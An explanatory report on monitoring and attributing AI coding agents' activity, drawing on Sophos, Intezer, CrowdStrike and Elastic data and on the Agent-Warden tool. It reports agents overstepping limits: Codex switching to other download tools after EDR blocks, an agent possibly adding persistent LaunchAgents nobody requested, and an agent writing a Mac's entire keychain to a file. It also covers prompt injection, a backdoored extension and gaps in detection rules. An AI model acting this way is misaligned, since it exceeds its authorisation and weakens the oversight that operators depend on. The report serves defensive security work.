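Cui and colleagues wrote the task, the rules and the expected graph themselves, so the 120 successes show that the program follows its rules. The comparison with Langfuse is less informative than it looks, because Langfuse follows work between programs only if those programs pass it a shared identifier, and the monitoring script didn't. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compare Agent-Warden's design with that of AgentSight, which matches model traffic to system events, but they did not test Agent-Warden against AgentSight or Falco.

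The Agent-Warden paper also reports that a background service read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main task, and the mark was still there. This gives some support to the hourly report example, though tens of seconds is a much easier test for a mark held in memory than an hour.

Agent-Warden does not report how many unrelated files and processes end up marked after a day of ordinary work, so nobody can tell how often an operator would have to investigate a meaningless mark.

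The overhead tests used a synthetic workload that created a process, ran a command, read and wrote files, and renamed a file. Each round repeated this cycle 1,000 times. Cui and colleagues ran 90 rounds on a 16-core AMD desktop processor (x86-64) and on an 8-core Phytium processor (ARM64), both with Linux kernel 6.8. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the increase over the same workload without monitoring.

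| Machine | Storage of marks | Added running time | Added system CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | Warden-Hash | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 0.6% ± 3.1 |
| x86-64 | Warden-Local | 1.1% ± 1.4 | 2.5% ± 3.3 |
| ARM64 | Warden-Hash | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.7% ± 0.8 |
| ARM64 | Warden-Local | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.7% ± 0.8 |

If the 90 rounds are independent, the standard error of the lowest figure is about 0.13 percentage points, so 0.2 percent is hard to distinguish from no slowdown. The 3.5 percent slowdown on ARM64 is clearer. The workload took 8.30 seconds there without monitoring, so monitoring added 0.29 seconds, or roughly 0.3 milliseconds per cycle, which a developer wouldn't notice on a single command.

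A real workstation may behave differently from the synthetic cycle. A monitor that follows only the agent's descendants can discard other processes' file activity early, but Agent-Warden has to check reads by every process, because any of them might open a marked file. Building a large project or backing up a disk involves far more reading than the synthetic cycle, and Cui and colleagues tested neither. They also used the same recent kernel throughout, so the claim that Warden-Hash works on older kernels is based only on its design.

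### Giving the agent an identity of its own

An operator can avoid much of this by separating the agent from the developer before the agent starts. The operating system then records the separation with each event, so the monitor doesn't have to infer it.

The most familiar way is to run the agent under a separate user account. If Claude Code runs as `dev-agent` and the developer as `dev`, every file access and program start is tied to one of those accounts. A container, which gives a group of processes its own view of the file system and other resources, also works if the monitor records which container each event came from. So does a Linux control group, a set of processes that the kernel tracks together. New processes join their parent's group and stay there when the parent exits.

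The methods fail in different places. The next table gives the party that each method would name as responsible.

| What happens | Recorded process starts | Agent-Warden | Separate account | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's shell exits and its test server keeps running | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| The developer's scheduled job runs a script the agent edited | scheduler | agent, while the mark lasts | developer | scheduler |
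| The agent schedules a job under its own account | scheduler | agent, if the mark reaches the job | agent | scheduler |
| The developer runs the agent's script in a terminal | developer | agent, while the mark lasts | developer | developer |
| The developer reviews the agent's file, then writes a letter in the same editor | developer | agent | developer | developer |

A separate account identifies the agent's own scheduled jobs, because `cron` runs each job under the account that owns it. It doesn't help with `report.sh`, which runs as the developer because it is on the developer's schedule. File ownership may help here, because a file that `dev-agent` creates belongs to `dev-agent`, and this survives a restart, unlike Agent-Warden's marks. But editing a file in place doesn't change its owner, so a script that the developer wrote still belongs to the developer after the agent edits it this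 way.

On Linux, running the agent under a separate account can preserve the link to the person who launched it. If the developer, logged in as `dev`, starts the agent with `sudo -u dev-agent`, the audit system normally records `dev-agent` as the account and `dev` as the original login.

Coding agents are useful partly because they have the developer's access. But under a separate account, Claude Code needs permission to change the project and may need credentials for the code repository and for downloading packages, all of which an operator has to grant one by one. Containers raise the same problem. Some developers also work in the same container as their agent, so the container identifies the workspace but not whether the developer or the agent ran a command.

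### Agent accounts on Windows

Windows has had agent accounts in preview since 2025. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that Copilot Actions, an agent that operates the user's applications, runs under an agent account rather than the logged-in user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the accompanying *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session in which the agent has its own desktop. Each agent has its own account, and one stated aim is to make its actions distinguishable from the user's.

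The support page, last updated in December 2025, describes the feature as a preview that is off by default. Only an administrator can switch it on, which enables it for every user of the machine. An agent can then get access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. These suit a coding agent less well than an assistant that sorts photographs. Visual Studio's default project folder, for example, is not among them.

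Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of tools that let an agent's maker choose how Windows isolates it. Under *session isolation*, the agent runs in a separate session under its own account, and Windows attributes all activity in the container to that identity. The identity can be local to the machine or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Under *process isolation*, Windows restricts the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach, but the code still runs in the user's environment.

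Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is fast, and GitHub Copilot CLI has adopted it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes a coding agent as running "in the user's session". Microsoft therefore expects coding agents, the kind this matters for most, to keep working in the developer's session. An operator can check which account a particular installation uses by asking the agent to run `whoami`.

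For this arrangement, Microsoft offers tags instead of a separate account. The agent's processes and tokens (the Windows records of a process's identity and permissions) "can be tagged for attribution". The page doesn't specify what a tag contains or which logs include it, and it describes Entra's role in distinguishing the agent's actions from a person's in the future tense.

Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. It lists Codex and GitHub Copilot as compatible and Anthropic among the companies expected to follow. It also reports that Microsoft postponed the identity controls that separate agent activity from employee activity. An operator who installed MXC in October could therefore contain an agent before being able to attribute activity to it, unless the agent used a session container. IlSoftware.it's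 *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* says a session container has a distinct Windows account, as Microsoft had announced in June.

MXC can produce activity reports for process containers on Windows, but they are a poor substitute for monitoring. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the reports list operations that the rules blocked or, in a permissive mode, would have blocked. If the rules allow Claude Code to read `config/test.env`, the report omits the read.

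Helper processes can also have their own account. According to Microsoft's documentation, each contained MCP server runs in a separate session under an agent user account. The server must be an `.exe` program registered through a Windows app package. Many MCP servers are scripts that run under Node or Python, so their developers would have to repackage them first.

### Which request, and why

If an agent has its own account, the account shows whether the agent or the developer performed an action directly. It doesn't show which request led to the action, or which session performed it if several run under the same account.

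Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain the gap by distinguishing a delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where information came from and where it went. Agent-Warden builds part of a provenance graph. An agent account adds one party to the delegation graph, but not the task or limits the developer gave it. Surapani and colleagues note that knowing which agent made a request doesn't establish that the agent was entitled to make it on someone's behalf.

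In the hourly report example, the operator can use Agent-Warden to trace the connection back to the edit at 10:05, then look in Claude Code's session log for an edit to `report.sh` at that time. The log may show that the developer asked for the report to include the checkout test. Or it may show that the model added the line that contacts 203.0.113.25 without a request from the developer, just after reading a file that contained instructions to do so. The account, the mark and the path through the graph would be the same in both cases.

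## When agents' ordinary work sets off intrusion alarms: a week of Sophos data

EDR software often has to decide whether to block an action while it is happening, with no record of what the developer asked for. Its rules describe what intruders do, such as decrypting saved passwords or setting a program to start at every login. Coding agents now do some of the same things during ordinary work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which rules these agents triggered on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026.

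### What the percentages measure

Sophos, which sells EDR software, counted hits on blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it. It included only activity it could trace to an agent, and sorted the hits by tactic, meaning the purpose an attacker would have for the action. Most of the categories come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

| Tactic | An attacker's purpose | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
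|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | steal passwords and other secrets | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution | run code on the machine | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | avoid detection | under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | direct a compromised machine from outside | under 4.1% | 34.0% |

An agent can trigger an evasion rule without trying to hide. Sophos attributes the high silent figures to network calls, child processes and command-line patterns that overlap with attackers' methods. The two columns also differ because Sophos chooses which rules block and which only record.

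Sophos counted unique machines, so an agent that retries a blocked download fifty times on one laptop counts only once. But Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran an agent without triggering an alarm. If 100 machines had blocking hits, the credential-access share would be the same whether 200 machines ran agents or 200,000. The 56.2 percent is therefore not the share of agents that tried to get at passwords, let alone the share that misbehaved.

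Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump", and the number of machines may be small. The third-largest blocking category, at 4.1 percent, covers programs with a low reputation score that agents tried to run. Sophos found none that appeared malicious. The smallest counts that give all three blocking percentages are 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Larger totals would also fit, but if the true total is near 73, a single machine changes a share by more than a percentage point.

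### Three blocked actions

The rule that triggered the most credential-access blocks detects programs that decrypt a browser's stored login data. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using GStack, an add-on pack of skills for coding agents, to control a browser. The process tree led from `bash` through GStack's browser program and Node to PowerShell, which called the Windows function that decrypts data for the current user. Password-stealing malware calls the same function, which works for any program running under the user's account.

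Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, because the agent was automating a browser session. The published record identifies the agent, the chain of programs and the decryption, but not which accounts the data belonged to, what the developer wanted done in the browser, or what GStack would have done with the result.

In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer with `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and ran several more variations ten minutes after that. It then switched to `bitsadmin`, which a different rule blocked. Attackers like both tools because Windows already includes them. Changing tools after a block used to be a good sign of a human intruder, since a simple malicious script would fail.

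The installer came from the real python.org, so the download was probably harmless. Sophos writes that Codex chose these tools unprompted, but the published events aren't enough to confirm this. The developer may have suggested `bitsadmin` during the ten-minute gap, or may have known nothing about any of the attempts. The timeline ends at the last block, so it doesn't show whether Codex eventually installed Python.

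The third example is harder to explain as ordinary work. Cursor ran a PowerShell script from a temporary folder, and that script tried to write another script into the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user signs in. A rule blocked the write. The second script's filename suggests a launcher for an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have its contents and couldn't confirm its purpose. Perhaps the developer was building EZConvert and wanted it to start automatically, but an attacker could have chosen the same name.

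The process ancestry identifies the agent in all three cases. The published records don't include the session or the request, so Sophos had to infer the purpose from a familiar add-on, a download address and a filename.

### How a rule loses its diagnostic value

Suppose a rule produces ten alerts a month at a company, and nine of them are for real attacks. The company's developers then start using coding agents, which trigger the same rule 90 times a month while doing harmless work. All the numbers in this table are invented.

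| Alerts in a month | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 9 | 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Added by agents | 0 | 90 | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| After agents | 9 | 91 | 9 of 100 (9%) |

The rule still detects the same nine attacks, but analysts now have ten times as many alerts to check, and 9 percent of those alerts point to an attack.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the general problem long before coding agents existed. Let *I* mean that an event is part of an intrusion and *A* that it raises an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

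*P*(*I*|*A*) = *P*(*I*)·*P*(*A*|*I*) / [*P*(*I*)·*P*(*A*|*I*) + *P*(not *I*)·*P*(*A*|not *I*)]

Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand adds about 100 false alarms, so only 2 percent of alarms are real. Axelsson expected operators to stop taking alarms seriously well before the share fell that low. Raising it to two thirds requires a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Agents make that rate harder to reach because they raise *P*(*A*|not *I*), the probability that harmless activity sets off an alarm.

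In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, published by the security company Intezer, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that some 73,000 of them, or 0.43 percent, were related to AI. Intezer classified 94.1 percent of these as noise, 5.8 percent as genuine security risks without a compromise, and 0.02 percent (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent, and the examples include phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

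For the noisiest detections, 77 to 99 percent of the AI-related alerts were harmless. Severity labels can be badly wrong. In one of Intezer's examples, a single detection at one customer produced 55 percent of all the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. The detection had misclassified a coding agent setting up a shell environment as an intruder copying tools between machines.

These alerts are growing quickly, but Intezer's growth figures are hard to reconcile. Fishbein reports a rise of 685 percent, or nearly eightfold, from February to June 2026, and applies that figure to both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts. Later, the same article gives an 18-fold increase over an undated six-month period. Coding agents account for most of the alerts in this category, but it also includes phishing and employees' use of chatbots.

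Another weakness is that Fishbein doesn't report an independent check of the alerts that Intezer labelled as noise. An attack carried out through a hijacked agent would resemble the agent's ordinary work, so it is the kind of attack most likely to be mislabelled as noise.

CrowdStrike, another EDR vendor, also reports a large volume of agent activity. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) says detection leads triggered by agents are "now tracking at 2.5x the rate" of those triggered by humans. In *CrowdStrike*, CyberScoop interprets this as 2.5 agent signals for every human one. CrowdStrike's press release instead says that agent-triggered leads *grew* at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones, which could be true even if agents still triggered few leads.

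A lead is a signal that may deserve investigation. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

### Whether conventional EDR can see agents

Chris Corde, chief product officer at the EDR vendor SentinelOne, says conventional EDR can't see agents at all because they "sit inside these agent platforms". Alspach (2026) interviewed him for *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'* a week after the company announced a product meant to fix this.

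Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Sophos's software recorded and blocked Claude Code's browser decryption, both of Codex's download tools, and Cursor's write to the startup folder. Corde's own description of the new product also undercuts the claim. The product combines prompts, collected with technology from a company SentinelOne acquired, with data from SentinelOne's existing EDR sensor, so the record of what the agent did comes from that sensor.

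Corde's argument about intent is stronger. He wants to detect an agent that drifts from what its user asked for, and Sophos's three records don't include the user's request.

Corde is also closer to being right about agents that run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) excludes such agents from the scope of its Windows detector because their processes and connections aren't visible from the host machine. Corde describes Claude on a user's device as a virtual machine with the language model built in, but Claude Code doesn't normally run that way.

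The Sophos data can't settle how much EDR misses, since they include only activity that triggered a rule.

### Tuning the rules and keeping them

Sophos recommends tuning some rules to allow for known agents and leaving others as they are. It has already tuned one that was more than five years old. The rule flagged a way of formatting text in PowerShell that malware authors use to disguise commands, and agents had begun to write PowerShell with similar formatting. The formatting does no damage by itself, so narrowing this rule carries relatively little risk.

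Elastic's documentation distinguishes tuning from exceptions. Tuning is for a rule that catches normal behaviour everywhere, while an exception is for a sound rule that fires on something known to be safe in one company's environment. The Hacker News suggests limiting rules by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. For the Python installer, an exception could require both that Codex is an ancestor and that the file comes from python.org, because requiring only Codex would also let through a download from an attacker's server.

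Exceptions can easily be too broad. In the forum post *FP* (for "false positive"), a user of Rapid7's security software describes a high-priority rule that fired whenever Claude Code checked which versions of Python were installed. The user's exception ignores any command containing the prefix that Claude Code gives to one of its temporary files. The user considered also checking the parent program's path, but judged the prefix sufficient and "zero-risk" so far. Because the exception doesn't check which program ran the command, malware could get past that rule by including the prefix, which is now on a public forum.

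Canale and Soulis explain why exceptions have to identify the program or the service it contacts. They call two programs *behavioural twins* if their processes and connections look the same but the software or the remote service differs. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same verdict. In tests on one workstation, two behaviour-only rules flagged every harmless twin of an agent.

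An exception that identifies Claude Code by its program file, signature or parent process still applies after a prompt injection hijacks the agent, because all three stay the same.

Attackers can also bring their own agents. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder who ran about a dozen agents inside a customer's network in May 2026 to write and test malware, coordinating them through a commercial coding assistant. A rule that exempted everything a known assistant starts could have missed some of that work.

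Some actions are dangerous even without an attacker. Fishbein describes an agent that needed one token and, to get it, wrote every secret in a Mac's keychain, the system's password store, to a temporary file. For a while, any program that could read the file could have taken all of the secrets. A rule that blocked this would have been right, whatever the developer intended. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) goes further and recommends monitoring agents the same way as human attackers, because they consider it futile to try to tell agents and people apart by their technical traces.

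Elastic has a rule that escalates alerts instead of tuning them down. If its endpoint software raises an alert on a program that a coding agent started, the rule normally adds a critical alert with a risk score of 99, because the activity may come from prompt injection or a compromised software package. Given Intezer's figures, most of those critical alerts would probably flag harmless activity. The rule makes more sense once an operator has tuned the underlying detections, because it then applies to fewer and more meaningful alerts.

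When a known agent's downloads or odd formatting trigger a blocking rule, an operator can often make the rule silent for that agent. The agent can then work without interruption, and the event is still recorded for later investigation. This is a poor choice for rules that detect access to credentials, because the agent will already have the secrets by the time anyone reads the record.

Fishbein also suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine that doesn't hold the developer's credentials. An operator who chooses a virtual machine also needs a sensor inside it.

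## One activity with two explanations: Elastic's investigation of a Claude Code session

Sophos's three examples were short, and none included the developer's request. Elastic reconstructed a longer record, covering four days of activity on a developer's Mac from 20 to 23 July 2026. Even with the added context, Elastic could not tell whether the developer was managing a dashboard remotely or an intruder was at work.

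Two separate searches led Elastic to the same Mac on 23 July. One began with a domain that programs running under Claude Code had contacted and that had a bad reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security vendors. The other began with a cluster of alerts, including one for an AI tool installing something that would keep running. The researchers then went back through the Mac's earlier telemetry.

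### Four days on one machine

A tunnel here is a lasting outbound connection from a laptop to a provider. The provider gives a service on the laptop a public web address and passes visitors' requests to that service through the connection. A LaunchAgent is a macOS settings file that tells the system to start a program when the user logs in. It can also make the program run at intervals or restart after it stops.

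| Date | What Elastic's software recorded | Connection to the activity on 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | malware alerts on two programs for private network connections, Pritunl and WireGuard | same machine, similar type of software |
| 21 July | a Python script contacted an analytics service, and `cat` wrote to the notes that Claude Code keeps about a project | possibly the same project |
| 22 July | a jump in alerts about child processes of AI tools | more agent activity, much of it probably routine |
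| 23 July | logins to tunnel addresses, new tunnels and LaunchAgents | the main sequence |

On 23 July, Claude Code was running with options that reduce approval prompts. A shell running under it kept requesting a login page at an address published by localhost.run, a free tunnel provider. When the page responded, the shell sent a username and password, requested a summary and extracted a figure labelled "spend". Similar requests for figures on spend and ads went to an address from Cloudflare's free tunnel service.

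Claude Code's descendant processes also started Cloudflare's tunnel program, which published a service on the laptop. They installed LaunchAgents to keep the service and its tunnels running. One LaunchAgent, a "watchdog", ran every 60 seconds.

The events of 20 July may be unrelated to the rest of the activity. Pritunl and WireGuard are ordinary products that a developer might use to reach a company network, and Elastic concedes that malware alerts on such programs can be noise. The script from 21 July is more likely to be related, because its name includes "landers", advertising shorthand for landing pages, and the requests two days later were for advertising figures. Elastic thinks, based on the script's form, that it was retrieving data rather than sending it out.

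### What each piece of evidence is worth

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Let *D* be the developer's own dashboard, *I* an intrusion and *E* a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives

*P*(*D*|*E*) / *P*(*I*|*E*) = [*P*(*D*) / *P*(*I*)] × [*P*(*E*|*D*) / *P*(*E*|*I*)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the dashboard and then learns about the LaunchAgents. If 60 percent of developers with a dashboard like this would install them, and 90 percent of intruders would, the odds fall to 6 to 1. A high-severity alert can therefore provide little evidence for one explanation over the other. The operator also can't treat every alert as independent evidence and multiply the odds again each time, because several alerts may follow from one decision to use free tunnels.

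Process ancestry is good evidence that the commands ran through Claude Code, but it doesn't favour either explanation, because it would be the same whoever asked for the work. The approval options don't help much either, since developers use them to save time.

Ancestry also covers only part of the activity. An alert on ngrok, another tunnel program, first appeared under `zsh`, and Elastic doesn't say whether that shell belonged to Claude Code. Later ngrok activity appeared under `launchd`, the macOS process that starts LaunchAgents, so it was outside Claude Code's part of the process tree.

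The reputation of the destinations slightly supports the intrusion explanation. VirusTotal has warnings about the tunnel providers' main domains because attackers use free tunnels, but those warnings apply to every customer and contain nothing about the particular address that the shell contacted.

The password on the command line is weaker evidence than it appears. Elastic describes it as sent in plaintext, but the addresses in its examples begin with `https`, so the connection to the tunnel provider was encrypted. The password was exposed in the process record, where anyone with access to the telemetry could read it. Repeated requests to a login page can resemble malware checking in with its controller, but they also fit a developer waiting for a new tunnel to start working. The request for advertising spend fits the developer explanation better.

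That argument depends on the tunnel address leading back to the developer's own laptop. If it led to somebody else's server, the same commands could have been reading another company's figures with a stolen password.

An intruder could have used the LaunchAgents to keep access to the machine, and a developer could have used them to keep a dashboard running after a restart. Their names make the developer explanation slightly more likely. They shared a prefix for one application and ended in plain words such as "server", "tunnel" and "watchdog", while an intruder would have reason to choose less conspicuous names. The session also searched for running programs related to its own work. Elastic thinks this looks more like checking on services than looking for security software, which also supports the developer explanation.

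One of the status messages contained the Russian word for "check". It could have come from a Russian-speaking developer, a model writing in that developer's language, or an intruder. An operator who knows that the developer works in Russian can ignore the word, but if nobody on the team works in Russian, it is one of the better pieces of evidence for an intrusion.

### Why Elastic left the question open

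The evidence leans towards the dashboard explanation. Elastic doesn't draw that conclusion, because both explanations fit the same telemetry and the reputation labels can't be used to decide between them.

Elastic's caution is justified because most of the evidence for the harmless explanation supports only the claim that a dashboard existed. An intruder who controlled the laptop could have published the developer's real dashboard, under its real name, to read it from elsewhere.

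A third explanation, between Elastic's two, is also possible. The developer may have asked Claude Code to make the dashboard available for one afternoon, and the agent may have added the LaunchAgents on its own. In that case, the agent created a permanent opening to the internet that the developer hadn't asked for, and no intruder was involved.

### What was missing from the record

| Missing evidence | What it could have shown | Would it have settled the matter? |
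|---|---|---|
| Arguments of Cloudflare's tunnel program | which local service the tunnel published | no, because either party could have published it |
| Replies from the dashboard | whose figures the shell requested | only if they clearly belonged to someone else |
| The user's request | whether someone asked for the tunnels and LaunchAgents | yes, if the developer wrote it |
| The rest of the agent's conversation | whether the idea came from the user, the model or text the agent had read | yes, for prompt injection or an agent exceeding its task |

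Elastic's software captured no arguments for the Cloudflare program. The published command is a reconstruction of what people typically run, so it can't show which service this tunnel exposed. The shell also discarded the replies to its login checks, so even a complete record of process arguments wouldn't have included them.

The request and conversation together would have been the most useful evidence, but an operator would still need to know who was typing. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes a later Elastic investigation in which an attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used Claude Code's editor extension to prepare tools and reach an outside server through a concealed connection. The attacker's requests would probably look like the developer's own in the session log. Mike Nichols, who manages Elastic's security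 business, told the publication that an attacker's activity through an agent "looks exactly like the employee who installed it".

So the operator also needs to check for remote logins or ask the developer. Elastic doesn't report doing either for the Mac. If the developer recognised the dashboard, the account and the LaunchAgents, a short call could have resolved most of the case.

Claude Code normally keeps the conversation on the laptop, but Elastic's account relies on endpoint telemetry and doesn't mention recovering the session log. A company can also collect these records centrally. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* explains that Claude Code can export the user's prompts, the results of tool calls, and whether the user or an automatic rule approved each call. Every event has a session identifier. The export is off by default, and even when an administrator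 turns it on, it hides prompt text and tool-call arguments unless further settings are changed.

In one of the three shorter cases that Elastic describes, an operator would have learned less from knowing the request. On another machine, Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection, tried to remove the quarantine mark that macOS puts on downloads, and tried to sign the program itself. A developer might reasonably ask for this to run a colleague's test build. But someone on the network could have replaced the file during the download, so even if the request was innocent, an operator would also have to examine the program.

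### Joining alerts from one session

Elastic's researchers had to assemble the sequence because separate rules flagged the LaunchAgents, the tunnel domains and the search for running programs. An analyst who received only one of these alerts would have had a much weaker case for either explanation.

The Elastic rule that assigns a risk score of 99 combines alerts automatically. In the version that Elastic (2026) updated on 25 November, the rule groups alerts by the AI tool they descend from and fires when a group contains at least two different detections. This reduces critical alerts from single, harmless actions.

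The rule would still have worked poorly on the July sequence. It runs every five minutes and looks back over nine minutes of data, so it can't join events that are hours or days apart. It counts only alerts from Elastic's endpoint software, so alerts from the separate network rules that flagged the tunnel domains don't count. It excludes the LaunchAgent alert by name, perhaps because that alert is already specific to AI tools. It would also miss any tunnel that `launchd` started.

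Grouping alerts by machine over a four-day window would catch more, but it would also include Pritunl, WireGuard and all other activity on the laptop. A session identifier from the agent would connect the agent's own actions better. Elastic presents the events of 23 July as one session, based on ancestry and timing, but refers to "sessions" when describing the approval options. The logins and the LaunchAgents could have come from different conversations.

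### Why Elastic keeps the alerts

Elastic advises analysts not to close alerts like these just because Claude Code or Cursor appears in the process tree. The activity was risky even if the developer wanted it, because a login page on the laptop was reachable from the internet, the process record contained a password, and the LaunchAgents could restore the connection after the session ended. *Hugging Face breach*, Elastic Security Labs' guide from the same month on detecting an AI-driven intrusion, likewise recommends alerting on outcomes such as credential access and persistence instead of trusting everything an AI tool starts.

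An operator who silences these alerts could miss an attack like the one in October. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), Cursor's marketplace distributed a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. The malicious code opened an outbound tunnel, retried the connection about every 60 seconds and, on Macs, installed a startup file, a sequence that broadly resembled the one in July.

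More specific evidence identified the October case as an attack. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, reports that his company, Phorion, found a backdoor in the extension itself. The inserted code added the attacker's key to the user's list of accepted logins and connected to the attacker's server. Its startup file on Macs also had a name that imitated Apple's, unlike the plainly named LaunchAgents in July. An operator who began ignoring tunnels and startup files around Claude Code after the July case might never have looked for the key.

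Elastic recommends writing down both explanations when the evidence supports both. Before deciding between them, the operator can save copies of the LaunchAgents and the session log, close the tunnel, change the password, and call the developer. If the dashboard is legitimate, the developer loses remote access for a while and probably needs a safer way to provide it.

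## Records supplied by the agent program: Elastic's log of 13 million tool calls

In the July investigation, endpoint telemetry recorded the commands that ran under Claude Code but not which conversation each belonged to. An agent program can supply that link itself. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company's security team used agent hooks to log Cursor's activity on employees' machines, starting in May 2026.

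### From a tool call to a log line

Suppose the developer in the checkout example uses Cursor's command-line agent instead of Claude Code, and the model asks for `npm test`.

1. Before running the command, Cursor starts Elastic's script and passes it a description of the event in JSON, a structured text format.
2. The script immediately answers that Cursor may go ahead.
3. The script adds a line to that day's log file in the developer's home directory.
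4. Elastic Agent, collection software that was already on the machine, reads the new line and sends it to a central database.
5. When the command finishes, Cursor calls the script again to report the result.

Step 2 is necessary because some hooks are blocking. Cursor waits for a response before it runs a command, calls an MCP tool, reads a file or starts a subagent (a helper agent that takes on part of the task). The response can allow the action, deny it or make Cursor ask the developer. Elastic's script always allows the action, because the company wanted a record without interrupting anyone's work. The script responds before it writes to the log file, so a problem with the file can't delay the agent, but a command may start before its log line is written.

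If the script crashes without returning a response, Cursor goes ahead by default. An administrator can reverse this for a particular hook, but Elastic kept the default. A fault in the script therefore leaves a gap in the log, and the developer notices nothing.

Elastic ran into two such silent failures. Cursor splits the script's path at spaces, so a script stored under `/Library/Application Support/` never ran. Cursor also read its hook settings only at start-up, so machines where it was already open looked correctly configured but sent no events. Cursor's *Hooks* documentation, as of September 2026, says that Cursor now reloads the settings automatically. An operator can test whether the hook works by running one command through the agent and checking that the record arrives.

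Elastic's Linux workstations had no device management, so the company distributed the hook through Cursor's administration console. Because the console sends out a command but no files, Elastic put a compressed copy of the script in the command, which unpacks the script, checks its fingerprint, installs it and runs it. Malware often installs itself in a similar way, so copying this method may trigger some EDR rules.

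### The failing test in two records

The table compares a process record for `npm test` with a hook record in Elastic's format. The values are invented.

| | Process record | Hook record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:15.06 | 10:02:14 |
| Action | `npm test` started | Cursor is about to run `npm test` |
| Agent | only as an ancestor in the process tree | `cursor`, command-line version |
| Tool | none | `Shell` |
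| Session | none | `f3b9...` |
| Model | none | the model's identifier |
| Person | operating-system account | operating-system account and email address |
| Process number | 4391, with parent 4388 | none |
| Test program's connection | in a separate record, under `node` (4402) | none |

The hook record identifies the agent and the session directly. It can also identify the request, because the description that Cursor passes to the script includes a `generation_id` that changes with every user message. Elastic didn't give this identifier its own searchable field, but each log line includes a copy of the original description.

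The hook record is better evidence than ancestry that the agent issued the command. A developer can type commands into the Cursor editor's built-in terminal, whose shell also descends from Cursor. A typed `npm test` would have a similar process tree but wouldn't trigger the hook, because it isn't a tool call.

An operator needs both records to trace the connection to 203.0.113.25 back to a session. The process tree links `node` to `npm test`, and the hook record links `npm test` to the session. As with session logs, the operator has to match the two by time and command text. Elastic's timestamps are in whole seconds, so the match is ambiguous if two sessions run the same command at nearly the same moment. The script could probably reduce this problem by logging its parent process ID.

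### Two months of events

In the first two months, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users, or roughly 14,000 per user. The command-line agent accounted for almost a fifth of the events, which surprised the company.

Despite the article's title, Elastic's log contains 13 million events, and the number of tool calls must be lower. Elastic registered one hook to run before a shell command, another to run after it, and a general hook to run after any successful tool call. A single successful command can therefore produce three events, and a file read can produce two. The log also includes session starts and ends. Elastic doesn't publish the number of tool calls.

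Elastic found that file reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. That figure may come from the query published beside it, which counts records by tool name. If so, the repeated events could distort the ratio. With two records for each read and three for each command, a four-to-one ratio of records would mean about six reads for every command.

Elastic doesn't compare its hook records with process records, so we can only infer what a log of program starts would have missed. If Cursor reads files inside its own process, as Claude Code does, such a log would miss those reads, which at four per command make up 80 percent of reads and commands combined. A monitor that records file opens could catch the reads, but it would have trouble telling the agent's reads from the editor's own, such as when the developer opens a file in a tab.

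The hooks also add entries to the process log, because Cursor starts the script as a new process for every event. Each file read now produces a program start entry. The entry doesn't contain the file's name, since Cursor passes the details through the script's input rather than its command line.

Before the rollout, Elastic's list of MCP servers contained only those that people remembered to mention. The hooks revealed more than 300 servers, 86 percent of them used by only one or two people, so a security review limited to the popular servers would skip most of them. A log of program starts would probably have been a poor substitute, because it would record the launch of a local server but not the calls to it, and nothing for a server on the internet.

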